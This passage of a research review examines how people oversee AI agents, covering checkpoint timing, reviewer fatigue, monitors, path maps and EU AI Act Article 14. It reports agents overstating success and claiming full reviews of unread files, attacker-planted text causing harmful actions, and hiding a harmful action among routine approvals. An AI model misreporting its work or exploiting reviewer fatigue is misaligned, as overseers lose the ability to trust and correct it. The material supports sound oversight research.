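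The studies differ mainly in what they count as an error. Gong and colleagues asked whether the description matched the changed files, while Yang and colleagues also checked claims that the work was complete or would function as intended. In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged, 69% of the problems involved overstated success. In one case, an agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the pull request the user wanted updated had not changed.

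A summary is therefore a reasonable guide to where to look in the code, but weak evidence that the code works. The user in that case found the problem by looking at the pull request itself, which still showed conflicts.

Relying on an agent's summary is riskier when the task is to review something, because the summary may be the only output the user sees. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested agents built on 12 models by asking them to review collections of files. In 68% of runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80% of those runs, its report claimed a full review or did not disclose the unread files.

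Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects researchers had planted, while agents that opened every file missed 32%. Simpler tasks did not reliably produce false claims, so the researchers designed these tasks to require thorough reading, and the rates do not apply to all reviews. A user can still check whether an agent opened every file by comparing the list of files with the agent's log, which takes far less time than repeating the review.

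### Spot checks and unfamiliar work

Some of the interviewed developers looked only at selected parts of the finished work. One checked that the agent had not missed important files. Another read the first line of each function, which gives its name and inputs, and asked whether the function was needed.

Such checks work well for errors that are visible at that level or occur in many places, but they are poor at finding one wrong line in a function that otherwise looks normal. If an agent has changed 20 functions and one contains a defect, a developer who reads five at random has a 25% chance of opening the defective one, and may still overlook the fault. She can improve her odds by choosing the functions where an error would be most likely or do the most harm, such as the one that handles refunds.

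Developers also trusted agents with work they didn't know enough to judge. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line and said "they looked legit". Such trust is reasonable if the user can test the result without understanding the code and can reverse any damage. It is much riskier when the code must be secure or handle unusual conditions, because a beginner may not know what to test.

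Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when their answers agreed. Agreement is strong evidence only if the agents tend to make different mistakes. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, tested 11 models on 212 programming tasks taken from real projects. For each task, the project's original change had introduced a defect that developers later repaired. One task required changing the order of two operations, but a simple reordering made the program read some data twice when it could be read only once. All 11 models made this mistake, so a user who compared their answers could have taken a shared error for confirmation.

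Asking an agent to review its own work also helps only partly. Claude Opus 5 completed the task and avoided the later defect in 25% of cases without a review and 36% with one, but the share of cases in which it completed the original task at all fell from 78% to 68%. When told what was wrong, five models could repair 91% of the same defects on average, so the main difficulty was noticing the problem, as it was for many of the people in the silent-defect experiment.

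### From short tasks to real projects

Two differences between ordinary work and the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that users would catch a smaller share of silent defects at work. Each task in the experiment involved one function and a short list of requirements, while a real project may have thousands of files and unwritten requirements. A third of the tasks contained a silent defect, which is probably a higher rate than in ordinary work, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

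However, participants had little reason to care about the code. One said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would check more if the task were serious. Developers working on their own projects know more about what the code should do, may have colleagues who review it, and may discover defects later by using the program. Current agents might make fewer simple mistakes, such as ignoring refunds, but the mistakes that remain could be harder to find.

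The real defects that Patel and colleagues collected show that experienced developers miss errors too. The original changes had passed review, and the median time before a repair was 88 days. In 129 of the 212 cases, the later test failed because the program gave a wrong result rather than crashing. In one case, a change to the testing tool Pytest passed its tests and review, but 23 days later users reported that Pytest was mistakenly collecting test files from installed packages.

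This collection cannot show how common silent defects are, because the researchers chose changes that had caused one. It also omits defects nobody has found. But it does show that the problem is not limited to short tasks with planted errors and does not depend on users trusting an AI.

Many developers are aware of the risk. In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, 13 named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern (*Hedwig*, 2026). But general worry may not help much if they feel as sure about a particular piece of faulty code as the participants in the experiment did. Users also seldom notice when an attacker has compromised an agent and is using it to deceive them.

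Records of everyday use have a different weakness, because they can miss errors that users don't notice. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and identified problems from developers' objections. The overall rate of problems fell over time, while inaccurate reports by agents made up a growing share of them. The fall could mean that agents were making fewer mistakes or that developers were missing more of them. To find out which, researchers would have to inspect a random sample of the work that developers had accepted without complaint.

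## How often an agent should stop for a check

Products differ widely in how often they stop for a check. Most of the 15 production systems surveyed in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* ask the user about individual commands or calls. But most of the nine agents that Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) tried in *When Should Users Check?* ran the whole task and left the user to check at the end. Frequent checks catch errors sooner, but they take more of the user's time and attention.

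### How errors add up

Suppose each step has the same chance *e* of going wrong, whatever happened before it. The probability that a run of *n* steps contains at least one error is then:

1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

If the agent errs on 2% of steps, about 45% of 30-step runs contain an error, and about 70% of 60-step runs do.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that such calculations assume a constant, independent error rate and an agent that never corrects itself. The researchers tested the first assumption by having language models keep a running total over many turns. When they planted wrong answers in a model's record of its earlier turns, the model made more mistakes later. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect.

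Errors also cluster because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks and errs on 4% of steps in the other half. Its average error rate is still 2%, but only 35% of 30-step runs contain an error. The runs that go wrong contain more errors on average, so a user who finds one error has more reason to look for others.

Researchers disagree about whether the risk of failure changes during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that it stays constant, so that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. In February 2026 he withdrew this proposal and, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis in which the failure rate fell as the task went on. A falling rate would favour early checks.

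However, Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot settle the question, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Zhao then gave a model 24 linked calculations, either as a whole task or as the first half of a 48-calculation task. The model got all of those 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. An error rate measured on short tasks may therefore be too low for long ones.

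Agents also repair some of their own mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in recorded runs, and the agents fixed 725 of them without help. They fixed 55% of errors in desktop tasks and 33% in web tasks, typically within two or three steps. A small model tested in *ReflectPO* (2026) recovered from only 19% of its wrong steps. If an agent makes an error on 2% of its steps and repairs half of those errors, the share of 30-step runs with an unrepaired error falls from 45% to 26%. Stopping such an agent immediately after every mistake would often waste the user's time, unless the mistake is irreversible.

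### A model of when to check

Zhou and colleagues watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks, such as booking a hotel and editing an image. When something went wrong, most participants followed the same cycle:

- **Confirm:** compare the current result with what they wanted.
- **Diagnose:** go through the steps from the beginning to find the first wrong one.
- **Correct:** tell the agent how to fix it.
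- **Redo:** wait while the agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

The researchers turned this cycle into a formula for the time a task should take. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time from there is:

*T*(*i*, *j*) = confirm + P(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at step *m*) × [diagnose + correct + redo + *V*(*m* − 1)]

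*V* is the shortest expected time to finish from a given verified step. If the check finds no error, the user continues from step *j*. If the first error was at step *m*, she inspects the steps up to *m*, explains the correction and waits for steps *m* to *j* to run again. She then continues from step *m* − 1, the last step she knows is right. The sum covers every step between *i* and *j* where the first error could be.

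There is always a check at the end, so a program can work backwards from it, choosing the next checkpoint that gives the smallest *T* for each possible starting step. In one of the researchers' examples, five steps have success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and every activity takes one unit of time. Once step 1 is verified, the best plan is to check after steps 2, 3 and 5, which puts the checks closest together where errors are most likely.

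### Three policies compared

The following example applies the formula to a 30-step run with a 2% error rate. The agent takes 10 seconds per step, and the user takes 10 seconds to confirm and 3 seconds to inspect each step during diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues used these timings to simulate image editing. The table leaves out the time spent explaining corrections, which is the same on average under all three policies.

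| Policy | User confirms and diagnoses | Agent works | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every step | 308.0 s | 306.1 s | 614.1 s |
| Check every ten steps | 45.6 s | 333.7 s | 379.3 s |
| Check only at the end | 39.8 s | 394.9 s | 434.7 s |

Checking every ten steps takes 13% less time than checking only at the end. All of the saving comes from the agent repeating less work, and the user spends six seconds more. Checking at intervals is better if she waits at the screen, but a single check at the end may suit her better if she does something else while the agent works, since it also interrupts her less.

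When errors are rare, the best interval is roughly:

√(2 × confirming time / (*e* × (inspection time per step + redo time per step)))

The best interval between checks here is about nine steps. It varies with the inverse square root of the error rate, so the error rate has to fall to a quarter before the interval doubles. On short tasks, a reliable agent may need no intermediate checks. In the researchers' simulation of a 16-step task, the best plan was to check almost every step when the agent succeeded at 70% of steps or fewer, and only at the end when it succeeded at 99%.

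### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Everyone did each kind of task twice, once with checks at the times the model recommended and once with a check only at the end.

Intermediate checks cut the average task time from 264.70 seconds to 228.86 seconds, or by 13.54%. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants (81%) preferred having the intermediate checks.

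The average probably overstates the benefit, because every run in the comparison contained an error. At the success rates the researchers assumed for the agent, about a third of runs would have no errors, and intermediate checks would only make those runs slower. The participants also never tried checking every step, which the researchers tested only in simulations.

But early errors may be common in practice. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had the AI model Claude trace the causes of failed runs by teams of agents. In 88 of these runs, the original fault typically appeared 18% of the way through and led to a visible failure much later.

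### When a check can miss the error

The model assumes that a check always reveals whether the work so far is correct. In the researchers' preliminary study, however, participants failed to identify an error in five of 40 runs. In three of those five, they saw that the result was wrong but did not find the step that caused it. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* also missed small but important errors when they reviewed a detailed record of an agent's steps.

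Suppose the user in the 30-step example notices only 40% of errors, close to the rate at which people fixed silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Suppose also that, as in the model, she never returns to work she has approved.

| Policy | Total time if she notices every error | Total time if she notices 40% | Runs that end with an error if she notices 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
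| Check every step | 614 s | 606 s | 31% |
| Check every ten steps | 379 s | 349 s | 31% |
| Check only at the end | 435 s | 354 s | 31% |

The last column is the same for all three policies because the user gets one chance to notice each error, whether early or late. If *d* is the detection rate, each step ends up right with probability (1 − *e*) / (1 − *ed*), which is about 98.8% here. The chance that all 30 steps end up right is 69%, compared with 55% without any checks.

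Under these assumptions, changing when checks happen does not reduce the number of errors that get through. Intermediate checks also save five seconds instead of 55, because the agent redoes work only when the user notices a problem.

More checks would catch more errors if the user reviewed everything afresh each time. An error in the first ten steps would then go through three checks, with a 78% chance that at least one would catch it. That figure holds only if the checks are independent, and someone who overlooks an assumption once may well overlook it again. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, participants spent 38% less time on each intermediate check than on a final one, which the researchers attribute to participants considering only the most recent steps.

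### When requests use up attention

So far, the user has been as likely to notice an error at the thirtieth check as at the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who tires. She judges every request correctly until she reaches her capacity *C*. After that, her reliability falls by two percentage points with each request, to a minimum of 20%:

reliability after *l* requests = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *l* − *C*))

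With a capacity of 25, she is down to 20% by the 65th request.

Turan applied this formula to 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which he had labelled as needing approval or as too dangerous to allow. Simple rules and a language model scored each action for risk, and the simulated system asked the reviewer about any that scored above a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets fewer dangerous actions run without review, but it tires the reviewer with more requests.

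| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking about everything was the less safe policy at all three capacities. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one harmful action among many routine ones. In another of Turan's simulations, a system that asked about 88% of routine actions let the harmful one through 40% of the time after 50 routine actions, while a system that asked about 26% of them still stopped it.

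No people took part in these simulations. Turan chose the shape of the fatigue curve, and he acknowledges that his main result follows directly from it. The 125 actions were also deliberately difficult, and a far larger share of them were dangerous than in ordinary work.

The best evidence on human fatigue comes from Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts. It supports the direction of the curve, although the testers were unreliable from the start. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also argues that reviewers should focus their limited attention on fewer cases, but its author had not measured whether this saved attention in his own system.

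### A few requests or one for every step

This invented example combines the effort of checking with limited attention. An agent takes 200 steps in a day, including ten dangerous ones spread evenly through the day. The user stops 60% of the dangerous steps among the first 20 the agent asks her to approve. After that, the rate falls by one percentage point per request, to a minimum of 10%. Any step the agent does not ask about goes ahead.

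| Policy | Dangerous steps she is asked about | Dangerous steps she stops | Time at 10 seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about all 200 steps | 10 | 2.1 | 33 minutes |
| Ask about 20 at random | 1 | 0.6 | 3 minutes |
| Ask about 20, including half of the dangerous ones | 5 | 3.0 | 3 minutes |
| Ask about 20, including 90% of the dangerous ones | 9 | 5.4 | 3 minutes |

Asking about only 20 steps is safer than asking about every step if those 20 include more than about 35% of the dangerous ones. Below that, it still saves half an hour but allows more harm. The result also depends on the user getting tired. If she kept catching 60% of dangerous steps all day, asking about every step would stop six of them, more than any of the shorter lists would. Asking slightly less often may make little difference, as in Yan's experiment.

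Choosing which steps to check is difficult. Duan and colleagues trained a system to predict which errors an agent would fail to repair, and it identified between 59% and 75% of them, depending on the agent's model. But the researchers had given it the location of each error, and a system in ordinary use would have to find the errors first.

### Actions that cannot be undone

An agent can ask for a check before an action that would be hard to reverse, even when it is unlikely to have made a mistake. The timing model does not show where to put these checks, because it assumes that the agent can always redo a wrong step. If the agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person, redoing the step does not undo the disclosure, so the check has to come before the action.

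Suppose four of the ten dangerous steps in the example cannot be undone, and the 20 requests include those four but none of the others. The user stops 2.4 dangerous steps, slightly more than the 2.1 she stops when the agent asks about everything. But all 2.4 are irreversible, compared with 0.8 of the 2.1. The six reversible errors go through, and she still has to notice them later to undo them.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, OpenAI's Operator already asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email.

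Deciding what counts as reversible is harder than it sounds. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always restore an agent's earlier context, but can only partly reverse what the agent has changed in the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for fully undoing an action:

- a complete record of the previous state exists;
- the user can restore it without anyone else's help;
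- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

Even a private file can fail to meet these conditions. In the researchers' tests, restoring a saved copy of a file also erased changes someone else had made after the copy was saved.

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes by how hard their actions are to reverse. They put 333 in the lowest class, for tools that only read information, and 115 in the highest, for irreversible actions. These ratings are uncertain, because when Sufi reviewed 148 of them with suggestions from an AI, only 75 of his ratings matched the originals, and most of the rest were higher.

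The researchers also applied several rules for when an agent should ask to recorded runs. In some of these runs, text planted by an attacker had led the agent to take a harmful action, which the researchers could identify in 29 cases.

| Rule | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Harmful actions it would have asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about severe actions only | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Ask about anything that changes data | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
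| Ask according to reversibility and what the agent has already read | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |

The reversibility rule covered 11 more harmful actions without reducing the number of approval requests, but all 11 depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible data leak. The rule for severe actions cut requests by 43% but covered half as many harmful actions as the rule for changes to data. Nobody answered these requests, so the coverage figures count the harmful actions a user would have had the chance to stop. A tired user might have approved many of the requests.

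Undoing an action may also leave its cause in place. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have made the same mistake again.

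## What helps users find an agent's errors, and at what cost

A well-timed check doesn't help if the user overlooks the error. Researchers have tried to improve detection by changing how people prepare for a check and what the screen shows them. Others argue that employers should organise the work differently, and European law will require makers of some AI systems to support human oversight.

### Practising with failures

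Warning people that a system can fail takes almost no effort, but letting them experience a failure may work much better. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared the two approaches with 24 engineering students, who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by opening readings such as tank levels and gas flows.

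The students first spent a four-hour session learning to find faults by hand. On another day, they practised with the aid for an hour. The researchers told all of them that the aid might fail and that they should check it. During practice, it worked perfectly for half the students. For the rest, it missed two of ten faults, and the experimenter told them how well they had detected faults. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed two faults and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

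| | Warned only | Warned, and practised with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who missed the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Students who missed the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |

The practice helped students a lot at the first missed fault, but they also opened about a third more readings than the other group during the long stretches when nothing was wrong. The other group had nearly caught up by the second missed fault, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first. A missed fault in a simulator does no harm, but someone who learns this lesson from an agent's error at work may already have lost a file or paid the wrong supplier.

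The practice did not help students detect the wrong diagnosis. About 74% of them ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who ordered it had opened every reading needed to prove the diagnosis wrong. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern, in which practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch more closely for missed alarms.

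Training therefore seems to protect people mainly against the kind of failure they have practised with, so users of agents would need to practise with many kinds, including dropped steps, actions beyond the task and reports that overstate success. The students took the test straight after practising, so the experiment did not measure how long the benefit lasts.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The students' results are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since practice reduced one kind of error but did not change the other. The closest evidence on agents is the silent-defect experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Participants fixed more defects after feedback on their results, though practice may explain part of that gain.

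### Being accountable for accuracy

People may check more carefully if they have to answer for the result. In another study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with an automated aid. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors.

The effect did not carry over clearly to airline pilots. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some pilots accountable in a 1998 experiment, their performance did not change significantly. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. Pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little. Careful pilots may also be more likely to feel accountable, in which case the feeling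 would not explain why they made fewer errors.

What people are accountable for at work probably affects how carefully they check an agent's output. A developer whose manager counts the changes she delivers has a reason to approve the agent's work quickly. If the manager sometimes asks how she knew a change was correct, she has a reason to test it. These conversations take some time for both of them, and she may start checking trivial work just to have an answer ready.

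### Thinking before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes a person think about a decision instead of accepting a recommendation automatically. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, some saw the AI's answer only if they asked for it, and some had to wait for it.

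Participants with these features over-relied significantly less than those who received the AI's recommendation with an explanation. This comparison combined the three features, so it does not show how much answering first helps by itself. Participants also tended to like and trust a system less when they performed better with it. A company that chooses its design by customer satisfaction might therefore remove the feature that helps users catch the most errors.

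People with a high "need for cognition", meaning they enjoy effortful thinking, benefited more than others. These features may therefore be least helpful to the users most likely to approve an agent's work without checking it.

Having users answer before they see the AI's answer suits a diagnosis better than a long task. A user who had to build a spreadsheet herself before seeing the agent's version would have no reason to use the agent. But she could first write down what a correct result should look like. Someone testing the billing code from the silent-defect experiment might note that a £40 charge followed by a £40 refund should leave a total of zero. This takes a few seconds and gives her an expected result that does not come from the agent.

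Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested a lighter form of forced thinking by asking people to name an assumption behind one step of an AI's plan. This reduced over-reliance without adding to mental load. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes similar questions at high-stakes moments, such as what evidence would change the user's mind, but does not test them. If the same question appeared at every step, users would probably learn to dismiss it like any other prompt.

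### Showing the paths an agent did not take

Some mistakes go unnoticed even when the user checks every step. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif et al., 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. She confirms that the agent read the website correctly and tells it to buy the tickets. At the entrance, she has to pay a surcharge because her request did not say where the children lived, and the agent had assumed that they all lived in the state.

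To catch this, the teacher would have to realise that residency affected the price. An agentic path map reveals such choices by showing what the agent would have found if it had chosen differently. Waypoint lists assumptions before the work starts, and Sidecar's decision cards show choices during the run. A path map appears after the agent has finished, so the user doesn't have to answer questions along the way.

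The researchers tested the idea on data analysis, where defensible choices can lead to opposite conclusions. Their questions included whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether a larger group of capuchin monkeys is more likely to win a fight. For each question, they had an AI agent carry out nine reasonable analyses that human experts had specified. Some results were positive and others negative.

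The map is a grid in which each column is one complete analysis, ordered from the lowest result to the highest. Each row is a possible choice, such as adjusting for gender, and a filled box means the analysis in that column made that choice. Clicking on a box shows the reason for the choice, and selecting a column shows its code.

The 48 participants knew some statistics but were not experts. Each answered one question with a map and the other with a single analysis, which was always the one with the lowest or highest result. They stated what they believed before and after seeing the results. The researchers then calculated how far each person had moved towards an extreme result:

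weight of advice = (final belief − initial belief) / (result shown − initial belief)

Someone who expects an effect of 2, sees a result of 10 and settles on 6 has a weight of 0.5. Someone who adopts the result completely has a weight of 1.

With a map, participants gave an extreme result 0.28 less weight on average (plausible range 0.15 to 0.41) and ended closer to the middle of the nine results. They spent about 138 seconds longer reviewing and rated the task 0.67 points more complex on a nine-point scale, but about two-thirds preferred the map. At the bookkeeper's £30 an hour, the extra time costs £1.15, which is cheap for an analysis that will influence an important decision but expensive for one of a hundred routine figures.

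Half of the maps showed all nine analyses, and half showed only the lowest, middle and highest. People who saw all nine seemed to give slightly less weight to the extremes, but the difference was too uncertain to rely on. Showing three may therefore be enough, provided the system can identify which three to show.

Participants rarely thought of alternatives themselves. When asked what they would try next, only six named a specific alternative variable or statistical model. One wanted to try other approaches but could not remember any. Telling such users to "consider the alternatives" would probably not help much.

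Giving less weight to an extreme result is different from finding an error. None of the nine analyses was the correct one, and in real work the extreme result may be the one that fits the user's situation. The single analysis in the experiment was always an extreme one, which made it as misleading as possible, so a map would probably make less difference beside a typical result. The researchers departed from their registered plan by excluding unusually high and low weights, and some participants found the task confusing.

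A map can also help people reach the conclusion they already favour. One participant chose the analysis that best matched their beliefs. Others moved towards the middle result, became less certain or looked for the one right analysis. The experts had already decided which alternatives were reasonable, but an agent that builds its own map could leave out the choice that matters, as the agent in the aquarium example did when it overlooked residency.

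### Why reading one report is not enough

Expert reviewers may also need to see alternative analyses. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave AI agents different personas and asked them to analyse the same data in politics, public health, psychology and biology. The agents often reached opposing conclusions, which tended to match their personas' beliefs. Yet 78% of their reports passed review by a majority of independent human experts.

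Each analysis could be defensible by itself, so those experts did not necessarily overlook anything in the reports. The problem was that nobody could see which other analyses were possible or how unusual the reported result was.

The study proposes the *m*-value, the probability that a plausible analysis would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. To estimate it, agents run many plausible analyses and record all the results. If 30 out of 1,000 support a claim at least as extreme, the *m*-value is 0.03. Among human researchers' analyses of immigration data, 13.5% had an *m*-value below 0.05, compared with the about 5% expected if analyses were chosen at random.

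One number is faster to read than a grid, but it doesn't show which choice changed the result. Because an unusual analysis may be the best one, a low *m*-value is a reason to ask how the analyst chose the method, not proof of a mistake.

### Linking an agent's choices to evidence

Path maps require extra runs to show what else the agent could have done. The method in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead organises the existing record so that a second AI model, the monitor, can point out which choices the user should check and cite the evidence.

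For a coding session, the method works in four steps:

1. It divides the record into small pieces, such as a paragraph the agent wrote or a tool call with its result, and notes where each piece came from.
2. It groups the pieces into episodes, each containing a request, what the agent did and how it replied.
3. It groups episodes that belong to the same task and keeps them in order.
4. The monitor compares them with the user's requirements, then names decisions the user should confirm and cites the relevant pieces.

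Fixed rules carry out the first three steps, so no language model rewrites the evidence before it reaches the monitor. In one illustration, an agent plans a session cleanup that would delete saved data the user wanted to keep. The monitor would identify that decision and point to both the user's requirement and the cleanup step.

The researchers tested eight models as monitors, with and without the organised record, on three sets of 100 cases. The table gives average scores across the models, calculated from the published results. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure how well the monitor located the relevant evidence.

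| What the monitor had to find | Ordinary record | Organised record |
|---|---|---|
| Code for a rule that was missing from the instructions | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Code that broke a documented rule but passed its tests | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| A decision in a real session that the user later objected to | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The middle row is closest to the silent defects that people found hard to catch. The organised record improved the average in that row by 0.15. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol was much better at locating the altered code but no better at explaining what had changed.

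In the real sessions, the best monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 61% of cases and the weakest in 37%. With ordinary records, the average for three of the models fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. The organised record raised the average for the longest third to 53%. These sessions included only decisions that a user had noticed and objected to, so decisions that nobody notices may be even harder for monitors to catch.

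Sun and colleagues also added the method to Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one, a change seemed to improve a model's score because test data had got into its training data. The monitor traced the samples, disclosed the problem and kept the original version. In another, a check of an online connection had passed by reusing a saved response without contacting the service. Across the five tasks, Codex disclosed all of the key problems with the added reviews and none without them. Because the five cases were chosen as illustrations, they cannot show how often the method would succeed.

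These results measure what the monitor finds, not what its user does with the findings. Suppose a user working alone catches 40% of an agent's errors. A monitor points to 60% of them, and she acts on nine out of ten of its correct warnings. If she relies on the warnings alone, she catches 54% of the errors. If she also catches 40% of the errors the monitor misses, her total rises to 70%. With a monitor that points to only 35% of the errors, relying on the warnings alone would leave her catching about 32%, fewer than she catches without it. To find out whether users keep looking for errors the monitor misses, researchers would need to have people work with the monitor on tasks that include such errors.

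### What employers can change

A better display may not help someone who is exhausted or has 20 minutes to approve a day's work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi therefore propose changes to the job itself:

- **Breaks and shifts.** Employers limit long sessions and divide the supervision of long or high-stakes runs among several people.
- **Rotation.** People switch between tasks, or between working with and without the agent.
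- **Unaided practice.** People regularly do the underlying work themselves, so that they can still judge it.
- **Incentives.** Employers remove output targets that discourage careful review, and choose reviewers who do not benefit from approving the work.
- **Planted errors.** Employers insert known mistakes and use missed ones as a signal that someone needs a break, a different task or more training.

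That position paper argues for these measures but does not test them, and the evidence from other research is uneven. Planting errors has some of the best support, because the students who had only been warned missed far fewer faults after the aid had failed them once. The case for unaided practice depends partly on whether using AI weakens skill, and the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on that.

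The lost time and output are easier to estimate. If an agent doubles a bookkeeper's output and she works without it one day in ten, she completes 19 days' worth of unaided work in ten days instead of 20, a loss of 5%. Planting 20 false payments among 1,000 adds an hour to her work if she spends three minutes checking each planted one. If she catches 16, her detection rate is probably between 56% and 94%, which is imprecise but better than guessing. The planted payments also make errors more common, which should make the real ones easier to spot. The employer must make sure none of the planted payments can go out.

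Setting aside time for review may matter as much as any of these measures, because some people approve an agent's requests when they are rushing to deliver something. Review takes time away from other work, and it will achieve little if the reviewer only runs general checks that could never expose the fault.

Employers could instead measure how people review, for example by tracking whether they approve just as many requests while spending less time on each. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who knew they were being monitored could also leave a page open to look diligent.

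These problems may not fade as people get used to agents, even though people learned to judge search results. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that a search engine gives the user something to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions while she keeps track of a changing plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. The silent-defect experiment modestly supports their argument, since people with more experience of agents were no better at fixing the defects.

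Developers often train models on people's approval, which could create a feedback loop. A tired reviewer may approve work because it sounds confident and is easy to skim, and a model trained on those approvals could learn to produce work that discourages scrutiny. This argument is plausible but not based on a measured effect. It still gives developers a reason to compare approvals with independent evidence of whether the work was right.

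### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires providers, the organisations that develop a high-risk system or put it on the market under their name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people assigned to do so must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies;
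- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

The article applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include many systems used in recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing, as well as AI safety components in products such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants could fall under it, but one that books holidays or writes ordinary business software usually would not. The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments, postpones the requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

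Critics object that assigning a person to oversee a system does not make its errors detectable. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that rules requiring such oversight list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at every decision. Awareness of automation bias is a particularly weak safeguard. In the spacecraft experiment, most of the students who had only been warned that the aid could fail still missed the first fault that came without an alarm.

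Defenders of the article can reply that, besides assigning a person to oversee the system, it requires the provider to build one that people can oversee, with suitable interfaces. Other parts of the Act require accuracy, risk management and records. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks are a sensible precaution, since Skitka's pairs, who worked side by side, caught no more errors than individuals did. An overseer who misses an error may still be able to stop the system or reverse a decision once someone complains.

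The reply is convincing about what the law requires, but it does not show that overseers will find errors. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, so a provider might offer a warning, a log and a stop button and argue that this is enough. A better answer to the objection would be to plant realistic errors in the system's work, have typical overseers review it under normal time pressure, and publish how many they catch.
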